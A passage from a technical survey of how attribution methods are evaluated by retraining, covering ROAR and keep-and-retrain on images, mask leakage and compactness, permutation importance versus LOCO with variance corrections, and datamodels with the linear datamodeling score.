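| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 | 71.03 |
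| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 | 53.38 |

Hooker and colleagues set keep-and-retrain aside because most methods scored within a narrow range, so it distinguishes them poorly. However, the order of the seven rankings is exactly reversed between the two ImageNet columns. VarGrad is the best when the new networks lose the top pixels and the worst when they keep them, while guided backpropagation goes from worst to best.

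A method that finds the important pixels should do well in both tests. The reversal suggests that something else about the masks affects accuracy, regardless of which pixels are important. Anything that raises accuracy in both tests helps a method in keep-and-retrain and hurts it in ROAR. Later work has found at least two such effects: a mask can reveal the class, and its shape can determine how much of the image a network can reconstruct.

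### What a fall in accuracy establishes

A good ROAR score means that the removed pixels held information about the label that new networks could not recover from the remaining pixels. ROAR therefore evaluates an attribution at the level of the training algorithm, and the result depends heavily on the data. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) similarly distinguishes deletion tests, which measure a particular model, from ROAR, which is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining tests do not directly assess the explanation of any single prediction.

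Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that "the model used during evaluation is not the same as the model" that produced the attribution scores. They defend ROAR by considering the possible outcomes. If accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original model may not have used them, in which case a bad ROAR score is correct. Or the same information may be present elsewhere in the input. Accuracy should then fall sharply once the last copy is removed, which is why they test several levels of removal.

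The thermometer example is a simple way to check this. Take the model that uses $x_1$ and ignores its copy $x_2$, and add a third feature of pure noise, which the model also ignores. A perfect attribution for this model gives $x_1$ all the credit and ties the other two at zero. The table shows the squared error after one, two and three removals:

| Order of removal | Frozen model | Retrained models |
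|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, noise | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| $x_1$, noise, $x_2$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $x_2$, $x_1$, noise | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| noise, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both orders that begin with $x_1$ are consistent with the perfect attribution, but only one produces a good retraining curve, and which one the tester uses is random. The order that begins with $x_2$ is wrong about the model but still produces the best possible curve.

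The sharp fall appears, as Hooker and colleagues expected, but it shows only that $x_1$ and $x_2$ can substitute for each other, not which one the model uses. The other half of the defence also fails, because in the first row removing $x_2$ raises the retrained error from 0 to 1 even though the original model used no information from $x_2$.

### A toy experiment with two right answers

Hooker and colleagues support their case with artificial data. Each input has 16 features,

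$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label is 1 if $z > 0$. The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed, while $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are random. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain $z$. The other twelve contain nothing but noise, including the noise $\eta$ that all sixteen share.

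Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve noise features. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly. Retrained models lost no accuracy until all the noise features, 75% of the total, were gone and informative ones were being removed. They conclude that testing without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

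But the fitted model does use the noise features. If $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent across features, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}.$$

For a noise feature, the first term is zero, but the second generally isn't. The model uses the noise features to subtract the shared noise $\eta$ from the informative ones. Removing them leaves that noise in the prediction, so the drop in accuracy reflects the model's actual use of them. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can cancel the shared noise by combining the four informative features.

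Both curves are therefore correct. The frozen curve shows that this model depends on the twelve features, even though the retraining curve shows that a retrained model doesn't need them.

Despite these problems, Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the unfamiliar inputs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a variant called DiffROAR and gives a practical reason to retrain: without it, the trends differed between architectures and datasets, possibly because the altered images were less familiar to some networks than to others. That is a strong argument for retraining when the aim is a general statement about gradients, but a weaker one when the aim is to explain one network, since different networks may really depend on different features.

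### Recomputing the scores after each retraining

Redundancy is easy to see in text. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that calls the movie great and also says the writer really liked it. If an attribution gives the credit to "great", ROAR masks that word, and a new model learns to use "liked" instead. The attribution then looks bad because accuracy stays high.

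Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks the top-scored words, retrains, computes scores with the new model, and masks again. Once "great" is gone, the new model should score "liked" highly, so the next round masks it. On the 16-feature data, ordinary ROAR with the model's weights as scores did worse than the ideal order, while the recursive version matched it. On a dataset of medical records with many repeated facts, only the recursive version showed that gradients were better than random.

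Recursion solves the redundancy problem, but after the first batch, the scores come from models retrained on data with features removed, not from the model being explained. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say that the test can evaluate only the architecture, not a specific model. They treat the spread over five seeds as a guide to what one might expect from a single model.

Even at that level, ROAR results don't generalise far beyond the method, task and architecture tested. Madsen and colleagues measure the area between the random curve and a method's curve, scaled so that zero means no better than random. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa, a transformer language model, and −13.9% for an older recurrent network.

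### Negative scores leave evidence behind

Integrated Gradients does worse than a random ranking of features. A useless method should do only as well as random, so Integrated Gradients must be doing something systematic.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result on three small image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was 79.54% when pixels were removed by Integrated Gradients score and 63.34% when they were removed at random. The paper's explanation is that the scores can be negative. A pixel gets a negative score if it lowers the network's confidence in the class. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so strongly negative pixels go last, even when they lie on the object. For example, the pixels with negative scores in a handwritten 7 can form a 1.

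The features left behind may even become more informative. Suppose 100 images share a feature, 30 from class A and 70 from class B, and the feature counts as evidence for B and against A. Before removal, an image with the feature has a 30% chance of being from class A. ROAR then deletes the feature from the B images, where its score is high, and leaves it in the A images, where its score is negative, so every image that still has the feature is from class A.

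Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude and ignores the sign. All three basic methods then did slightly better than random. So the finding that these methods do worse than random applies to signed rankings, and it doesn't show that gradients contain no information about which pixels matter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, which gave them an advantage, but squaring alone explains only a small part of their lead.

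Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain and dispute the claim that it cannot distinguish between attribution methods. They think it only looked weak because Hooker and colleagues compared it with ROAR results that mixed signed and unsigned scores. When Cai and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels in CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.86% for Integrated Gradients, 72.58% for plain gradients and 63.34% for random. Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, which they count in the test's favour because theory predicts it. Choosing a test this way is risky, because a test chosen for agreeing with a theory can no longer be used to check that theory.

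They also propose a version that takes less compute and stays closer to the explained network. It freezes that network's hidden layers and adjusts only the final layer, which turns the learned features into class scores. With 10% of the pixels left in CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31.57% for Integrated Gradients and 19.12% for random pixel selection. Part of the gap to the 83.86% above comes from training on less data, with fewer passes over it. The rest probably comes from what new networks learn about damaged pictures, which the explained network never learned.

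### How a mask can give away the class

Retraining also lets the new networks learn from where pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the object is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR greys out that side of the image. This removes the object completely, but a new network can still predict the class from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so a perfect attribution gets the worst possible score.

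They write the information that the altered image $x'$ contains about the class $C$ as a sum, with $M$ for the mask:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class that the visible pixels add for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, as it usually can when they are all the same grey, the third term is zero and the second counts in full. In the left-and-right example, the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The result is 1 bit, all from the mask, which is enough to identify the class every time.

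Masks from real attribution methods can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, as black-and-white patterns without any of the original picture. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The class information gets into the mask through the stored network, which processes the whole image and recognises the object before the scores are computed. L2X similarly learned to encode a digit in the position of a single pixel, but Integrated Gradients was not trained to do this.

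Leakage also occurs in text. Madsen and colleagues point out that if an attribution marks "bad" as evidence of a negative review, ROAR masks it in negative reviews, so a review where "bad" is still visible is probably positive. They argue that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more. This is right for ROAR, where leakage keeps accuracy high and high accuracy counts against the attribution. In keep-and-retrain, leakage can make an attribution look more faithful than it is, because high accuracy counts in its favor. Some of the 83.86% for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the mask and not from the pixels it kept.

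ROAD's infill reduces the leak by making the mask much harder to see. On a frozen network, it improved agreement between removing the most important features first and removing the least important first. Rong and colleagues found the same with retraining, where the correlation rose from −0.01 with a fixed grey fill to 0.61 with ROAD's infill. Leakage therefore probably caused much of the conflict between ROAR and keep-and-retrain.

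When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining was 0.15 with a fixed grey in their place and 0.84 with the infill. Rong and colleagues conclude that testers can skip the retraining. The agreement is useful, but as the thermometer example showed, good infill makes a test of the frozen network behave more like a retraining test, so ROAR still doesn't test the frozen network.

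### Better scores without knowing more about the model

The last problem is that a ranking can do well in ROAR without containing any information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) proves this with an example that uses two bits.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be $Y = X_1$. The attribution scores depend on the model, and are (2, 1) half the time and (1, 2) the other half. ROAR removes the feature with the higher score and trains a new network on the other feature.

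- With scores (2, 1), ROAR removes $X_1$. The new network sees only $X_2$, which has nothing to do with the label, and gets 50% right.
- With scores (1, 2), ROAR removes $X_2$. The new network sees the label itself and gets 100% right.

The average accuracy is 75%. Suppose we replace both scores with their sum and subtract a small $\varepsilon$ from the second. The scores are then $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$ in both cases, so ROAR always removes $X_1$ and the accuracy is always 50%. Lower accuracy is better under ROAR, so the new scores do better than the original ones. But they are the same for every model, so they have lost the one bit of information about the model that the original scores carried.

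A model that relies on $X_2$ is still worth explaining, because people often ask for an explanation to find out whether a model relies on something useless. The scores (1, 2) would describe such a model exactly, yet they get the worst result that ROAR can give.

The data processing inequality implies that transforming a set of attribution scores without looking at the model again cannot add information about the model. The transformed scores can still do better on ROAR, and Song and colleagues looked for transformations that do this on real images.

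They started with two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, was:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

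Masking a rectangle that covers a tenth of the picture lowers accuracy more than masking scattered pixels that cover 70% of it. A network can reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a compact mask can hide a whole head or wing, which the network can't reconstruct. Leakage is a separate effect that raises accuracy, because the mask itself reveals the class.

Removing pixels in compact regions may help explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread more widely over the image. VarGrad reduced accuracy on Birdsnap to 9.23%, but a random rectangle, chosen without using any network, reduced it to 5.3% on a similar dataset. The networks and images differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they do show that a very low accuracy isn't enough to conclude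 that a method has identified what the network relies on. Compactness may also explain why VarGrad did so badly in keep-and-retrain, since a tenth of the pixels in one clump shows less of a scene than a tenth scattered across it.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps, which makes the masks more compact. They used either a Gaussian blur or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. With three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, there were 81 comparisons for each filter. The table counts how often smoothing lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the score:

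| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many individual differences were small. Results were mixed for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. The ROAD results show that better infill does not remove this bias. Across the unsmoothed maps, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

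The smoothed maps could still be better explanations despite these counts. Scores for single pixels are noisy, and averaging over neighbours can rank the regions more accurately even though it adds no information about the model. The inequality limits how much information about the model a map contains, but not how accurately the map ranks the regions. The random rectangle is more convincing evidence because it contains no information about the model.

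Song and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes ROAR scores also report how smooth the masks are. Testers could also use a better control than scattered random pixels by giving each image the mask of another, randomly chosen image. The control masks would then be as compact as the method's own and as likely to cover the centre of the picture. If a method beats that control, its advantage must depend on which pixels it chose for each image.

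## Measuring a feature's importance for a fitted model and for a learner

ROAR removes different pixels from each image. In tabular data, a column means the same thing in every row, so analysts usually want one importance score per feature for the whole dataset. Statisticians have separate names for a feature's importance to one fitted model and its importance to the learner, their word for the training algorithm.

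### Shuffling a column and leaving it out

The best-known score is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst measures a fitted model's error on test data, shuffles the values of one column among the rows, and measures the error of the same model again. The increase is the feature's importance:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

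Here $L$ is the loss, $X_{-j}$ stands for the other features, and $\tilde X_j$ is the value of feature $j$ from a random row.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, separate two versions of this score. Model importance is $\mathrm{PFI}_j(f)$ for one fixed model. Learner importance is its expected value over the models that the learner produces from different training samples, which an analyst can estimate by fitting $m$ models:

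$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{PFI}_j(f)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} \widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_j(f_d).$$

Each $f_d$ is trained on its own sample, and the analyst shuffles the column in the rows left out of that sample. Learner importance is therefore an average of frozen-model tests, even though computing it takes $m$ fits.

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, is a retraining test ("covariate" is another word for feature). It compares the original model with a model $f_{-j}$ that the same learner fits without the feature:

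$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

With the two identical thermometers, shuffling one thermometer's readings raises the squared error by 2 in a model that uses them and by 1 on average over models. The LOCO importance of either thermometer is 0.

LOCO and permutation importance can also differ a lot when the correlation is weaker. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package for such scores and tries it on simulated data with $y = 2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise. Another feature, $x_2$, has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. If the features have variance 1, shuffling $x_1$ in the true function adds 2² × 2 = 8 to the squared error. Refitting without $x_1$ adds only 2² × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44, because $x_2$ supplies most of the missing information. A random forest fitted to these data had a permutation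 importance of 6.67 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$, so its predictions depended slightly on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ has no effect on $y$.

Most software measures a feature's importance only for the fitted model. Of the seven R packages that Burk and colleagues compare, only xplainfi and vimp can refit models to measure learner importance. Users of xplainfi get model importance by passing in a trained model with one test set, and learner importance by passing in an untrained learner with a plan for resampling the data.

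### The variance that one model leaves out

An analyst with a single model can still put a confidence interval around a feature's importance for that model. Each of the $n_2$ test rows gives an increase in loss, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those increases divided by $\sqrt{n_2}$. This interval is valid for that model, and its width shrinks to zero as the test set grows.

For a claim about the learner, the interval is too narrow, because a different training sample would have produced a different model. The variance of an importance estimate has two parts:

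$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_j\big) = \mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_j \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_F\big[\mathrm{PFI}_j(f)\big].$$

The first part comes from the limited number of test rows and the random shuffling. The second comes from differences between fitted models, so estimating it requires more than one of them. For a thermometer model that uses the first reading, the interval would narrow around 2 as the test data grew, even though the learner importance is 1.

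Molnar and colleagues used data on 918 patients to predict heart disease with a random forest. They used a version of permutation importance that preserves the correlations between features. Cholesterol and the resting ECG ranked high for one forest, while the patient's sex and an ECG reading taken during exercise ranked higher in the average over 15 refits. This is weak evidence that importance differs between the fitted model and the learner in this example, because the intervals for all four features included zero. Only the type of chest pain and the slope of one ECG segment stood out, and they did so in both analyses.

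### Refits that share data

With unlimited data, the analyst could draw new training and test rows for every refit. The variance of the average importance would be $S^2/m$, where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the $m$ importances. In practice, the analyst has one dataset and, for each refit, either subsamples it (takes part of the rows) or bootstraps it (draws rows with replacement). The training sets overlap, so the importances are correlated.

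If each importance has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2\big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\big)$. But the expected value of $S^2$ is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because $S^2$ excludes the variation that all the refits share. The right multiple of $S^2$ for estimating the variance of the average is therefore $\frac{1}{m} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$.

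Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003 for estimates of prediction error. It amounts to setting $\rho$ to the share of the data held out for testing. With $n_1$ training rows and $n_2$ test rows, this gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right) S^2.$$

Molnar and colleagues apply this correction to importance scores and build the interval from a t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. They call it rough because it assumes that the correlation depends only on how many rows the training sets share, not on which ones.

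In a made-up example, an analyst fits five models, each to a random 400 of 600 rows, and tests each on the other 200. One feature's importances are 0.32, 0.08, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.20, so the average is 0.20 and $S^2$ is 0.009. For the first model, the increases in loss have a standard deviation of 0.28 across the test rows.

| Based on | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.28 / √200 = 0.020 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
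| Five refits, uncorrected | √(0.009 × 1/5) = 0.042 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| Five refits, corrected | √(0.009 × (1/5 + 200/400)) = 0.079 | −0.02 to 0.42 |

The first interval doesn't contain the average of 0.20. The uncorrected interval excludes zero and the corrected one includes it, so whether the analyst can say that the learner relies on this feature depends on the correction.

Fifteen refits with the same spread would give an interval of 0.15 to 0.25 without the correction and 0.05 to 0.35 with it. As the number of refits grows, the width of the uncorrected interval shrinks towards zero. The corrected standard error never falls below √(0.009 × 0.5) = 0.067, which makes sense because refitting does not add to the 600 rows.

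Molnar and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data, where they could compute the learner importance almost exactly. They repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times with 15 refits each and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the right value. These are the percentages for permutation importance with 1,000 rows and a linear relationship:

| Learner | New data for each refit | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
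|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 95 | 25 | 68 | 21 | 60 |
| Random forest | 95 | 42 | 90 | 38 | 86 |
| Decision tree | 95 | 42 | 90 | 34 | 81 |

The correction improves coverage a great deal, but coverage for the linear model is still far from the nominal level. Going from 2 to 30 refits made coverage worse, because the intervals kept narrowing while the information in the data stayed the same. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend about 15 refits. Burk and colleagues cite newer advice to use 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows for training, which lowers $n_2/n_1$ from 0.58 in the simulations above to 0.11.

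The correction accounts for data shared between refits. If the claim is only about seeds, with the training and test rows held fixed, the refits are independent and $S^2/m$ is enough. But an interval based on $S^2/m$ would not account for variation between training samples.

The same applies to any other step the analyst carries out only once. Analysts often fill each gap in a dataset with a single guess and then treat the guesses as real data. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* reports that the resulting intervals are too narrow even with the correction for shared data. In most cases, only filling the gaps many times and pooling the results brought coverage close to 95%. When the guess was the column's average, the intervals for permutation importance became narrower as more values went missing. In a wine-quality dataset with 40% of the values deleted, filling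 gaps with the average also greatly underestimated the importance of alcohol, the top feature.

Even a good interval for a feature's importance to the learner may not cover its importance in the data. Burk and colleagues computed corrected intervals for gradient-boosted trees on their simulated data, measuring importance as the loss in $R^2$, the share of variance explained. The interval for $x_2$ ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017. It excludes zero although $x_2$ has no effect on $y$, which can be correct for the learner because the fitted trees make slight use of $x_2$.

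### Does importance need another model?

Hooker and Mentch (2019) object to permutation importance itself in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*. (Giles Hooker is not the Hooker who proposed ROAR.) Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates rows unlike any in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows describing pregnant men, and the model's predictions for those rows count towards the importance score.

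They simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, so a correct ranking by weight would tie them. The first two had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked the features correctly. In a variant where the two correlated features had weights of 0.8, larger samples reduced the error but did not remove it when the correlation was strong.

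The forest's mistake comes from how trees predict. Suppose $y$ depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is nearly equal to it, so the training points lie along a diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ can pair a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, in a corner with no data. Each tree predicts the average of the training points in the same leaf, and a leaf that covers this corner contains only points from the diagonal. In some leaves those points have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. The prediction therefore depends on $x_2$ too, and shuffling $x_2$ raises the error. Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal.

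Learner importance also overrates correlated features. The rankings in the simulation were already averages over 50 datasets, with new models trained on each, so averaging over refits does not remove the overrating.

Hooker and Mentch recommend dropping the feature and refitting, shuffling it in the training data and refitting, or replacing its values with draws that are consistent with the other features. The title of the 2021 journal version, written with Siyu Zhou, includes their conclusion that "Variable Importance Requires at Least One More Model". For the third method, the extra model can be a model of how the feature depends on the others, used without changing the predictor's weights.

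In the simulations, these alternatives ranked the features in the same order. For a linear model with weight $\beta_j$, dropping the feature and refitting gives an importance of roughly $\beta_j^2$ times the variance of $x_j$ that the other features cannot predict. A feature's importance therefore falls as its correlation with the others rises, even if its weight stays the same. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this and suggest removing features in pairs as well.

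A good reply to their argument is that the extra model changes the question. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives an example in which $x_2$ is an almost exact copy of $x_1$ and neither has anything to do with the target. A linear model fitted to 7,000 rows still contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. On real rows the two parts of this term cancel, and the model predicts almost perfectly, with a squared error of about 0.01. Shuffling $x_1$ stops them from cancelling, and this term alone then adds 0.36² × 2 = 0.26 to the error. LOCO correctly gives both features no importance for predicting the target. Permutation importance is also correct to give them importance for this model, because the model would make large errors if the two columns stopped matching.

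Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the weights in the true function. Their criticism succeeds by that standard, which is the right one for a scientist who wants to learn about the data. But it does not show that permutation importance misdescribes the forest, whose predictions do depend on both features in the corners of the feature space that contain no data. As with blacked-out image patches, whether those predictions matter depends on how the model will be used. They do not matter for combinations it will never be given, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant.

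### One ensemble or many explanations

Averaging a feature's importance across separate models estimates learner importance by definition. An analyst could instead average the models' predictions and compute the importance once, for the ensemble. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares how well the two methods estimate a different quantity, the importance $\psi_\star$ that a feature would have for the best possible predictor.

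For LOCO, the error of the estimate $\hat\psi_j$ is

$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_{\star,j} = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model, meaning how far its expected loss is above the lowest possible, and $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is the same for the model without the feature. The last term is sampling error. Averaging importances leaves every model's excess risk as it was, whereas averaging predictions reduces it. With squared error and $B$ models whose outputs have correlation $\rho$, the ensemble multiplies the error by

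$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B},$$

leaving sampling error aside. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. It applies only to the error that comes from variation between models, since averaging cannot remove a mistake that they all make.

Simulations with 20 features agreed with the theory. The ensemble gave more accurate scores with both LOCO and SAGE, a method that divides the model's performance among the features. The advantage was larger when the models were trained on different samples than when they differed only in their random choices. Another test used data from 572 breast cancer patients, with 10 genes known to drive the disease subtypes and 40 whose values had been shuffled. LOCO on an ensemble of ten models found the known genes sooner than the average of ten separate LOCO scores.

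The largest application predicts body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. The ensemble's importance scores and the averaged scores of the single models both highlighted leptin and other proteins with known links to body fat. Only the ensemble gave clear importance to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, as the error bars on their averaged scores largely overlapped zero. The biology makes the ensemble's result plausible, but there is no known right answer to check it against.

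The choice made almost no difference to permutation importance in the simulations. Permutation importance compares the same model's loss with and without permuting the feature, so most of the model's excess risk cancels. The two approaches give exactly the same scores for Integrated Gradients, because the method is linear in the model.

The result for permutation importance assumes that every combination of feature values can occur, which rules out very strong dependence. The two thermometers violate this assumption, and for them averaging the models gives a different importance from averaging the models' importances. Averaging a model that uses $x_1$ with one that uses $x_2$ gives the ensemble $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, in which shuffling $x_1$ adds (½)² × 2 = 0.5 to the error. The average of the separate importances is 1. The ensemble relies on each reading less than its members do on average because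 it also uses the other reading. Its scores are model importance for a new model, so they are the right ones for someone who deploys the ensemble, but they do not describe what a typical single model from this learner uses.

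## Testing a data attribution against models retrained over many seeds

A training example can't be removed from a finished model, so testing a data attribution usually means retraining. Leaving out one example at a time works poorly, because removing one example in 50,000 usually changes the output much less than changing the seed does. A better approach is to train many models, leaving a different random set of thousands of examples out of each, and then work out what each example contributed.

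### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned this into a procedure. For one image $x$ whose classification needs explaining:

1. Draw a random subset $S_i$ of the training set, containing a fixed share $\alpha$ of the examples.
2. Train a new network on $S_i$, starting from random weights.
3. Record the network's margin on $x$, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. A positive margin means that the network is right.
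4. Repeat many times with new subsets.
5. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which examples were in the subset:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j \in S'} \theta_j.$$

The weight $\theta_j$ is the attribution score of training example $j$. There are as many weights as training examples, so Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted the outputs of networks trained on new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

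The CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in 17 seconds on one GPU. Other subset sizes brought the total to 3.15 million networks. The same networks can be used for every image, by fitting a separate regression to their margins on each one. Each training image is in about 150,000 of the 300,000 subsets, so every run helps to estimate all 50,000 weights in a regression, whereas a leave-one-out run helps to estimate only one.

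To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This figure pools many images, so it is high partly because some images are easier than others, and a datamodel can capture that difference without identifying which training examples matter. The correlation was also strong for individual images.

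A harder test is to remove deliberately chosen images, since the datamodels were fitted only to random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, picked in several ways, and the predicted changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual changes. They also used datamodels to look for small sets of training images that a correct classification depends on. For a fifth of the 300 test images, removing fewer than 40 training images made retrained networks wrong on average, while the best rival method had to remove more than 600 to do the same.

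The regression uses only one network per subset, so each recorded margin depends partly on that network's seed. But the seed isn't an input to the datamodel, so the best it can predict is the average margin over seeds. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly write that datamodeling "studies model classes, not specific models".

### The weights depend on the size of the subsets

Datamodel weights are not leave-one-out effects, even without any noise. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a photograph, and the margin on $x$ is 1 if the network has seen at least one copy and 0 otherwise. Adding a copy then makes a difference only when the other is missing. If each copy is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the weight of each is $1-p$:

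| Share of the data in each subset | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 |
| All but one example | 0 |

Each of the three values is correct for the removal it describes. Someone who plans to delete one photograph needs the last value, and someone choosing which half of a collection to keep needs the first.

The linear form also limits how well an attribution can predict margins, even when training has no randomness, as in this example. At 50%, the best linear function predicts 0.25 with neither copy, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true margins are 0, 1 and 1. The correlation between the predicted and true margins is 0.82.

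### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the datamodel's own test into a general one, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. (This is not the Park who proposed GOAR.) Any data attribution gives each training example $j$ a score $\tau_j(x)$. Adding up the scores of the examples in a subset gives a prediction for a model trained on that subset, and the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and what the retrained models do:

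$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, x) = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_R(x; S_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{j \in S_i} \tau_j(x)\Big\}_{i=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, $M$ is the number of subsets, and $\bar f_R(x; S_i)$ is the mean output of $R$ models trained on $S_i$ with different seeds. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set, 500 in total, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

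A made-up case with four training examples shows how this works. An attribution gives them the scores $a = 4$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = -2$, and the tester trains models on every pair:

| Trained on | Sum of scores | Output, averaged over many runs | Output of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 5 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| $a, c$ | 4 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| $a, d$ | 2 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| $b, c$ | 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| $b, d$ | −1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
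| $c, d$ | −2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| **LDS** | | **0.94** | **0.77** |

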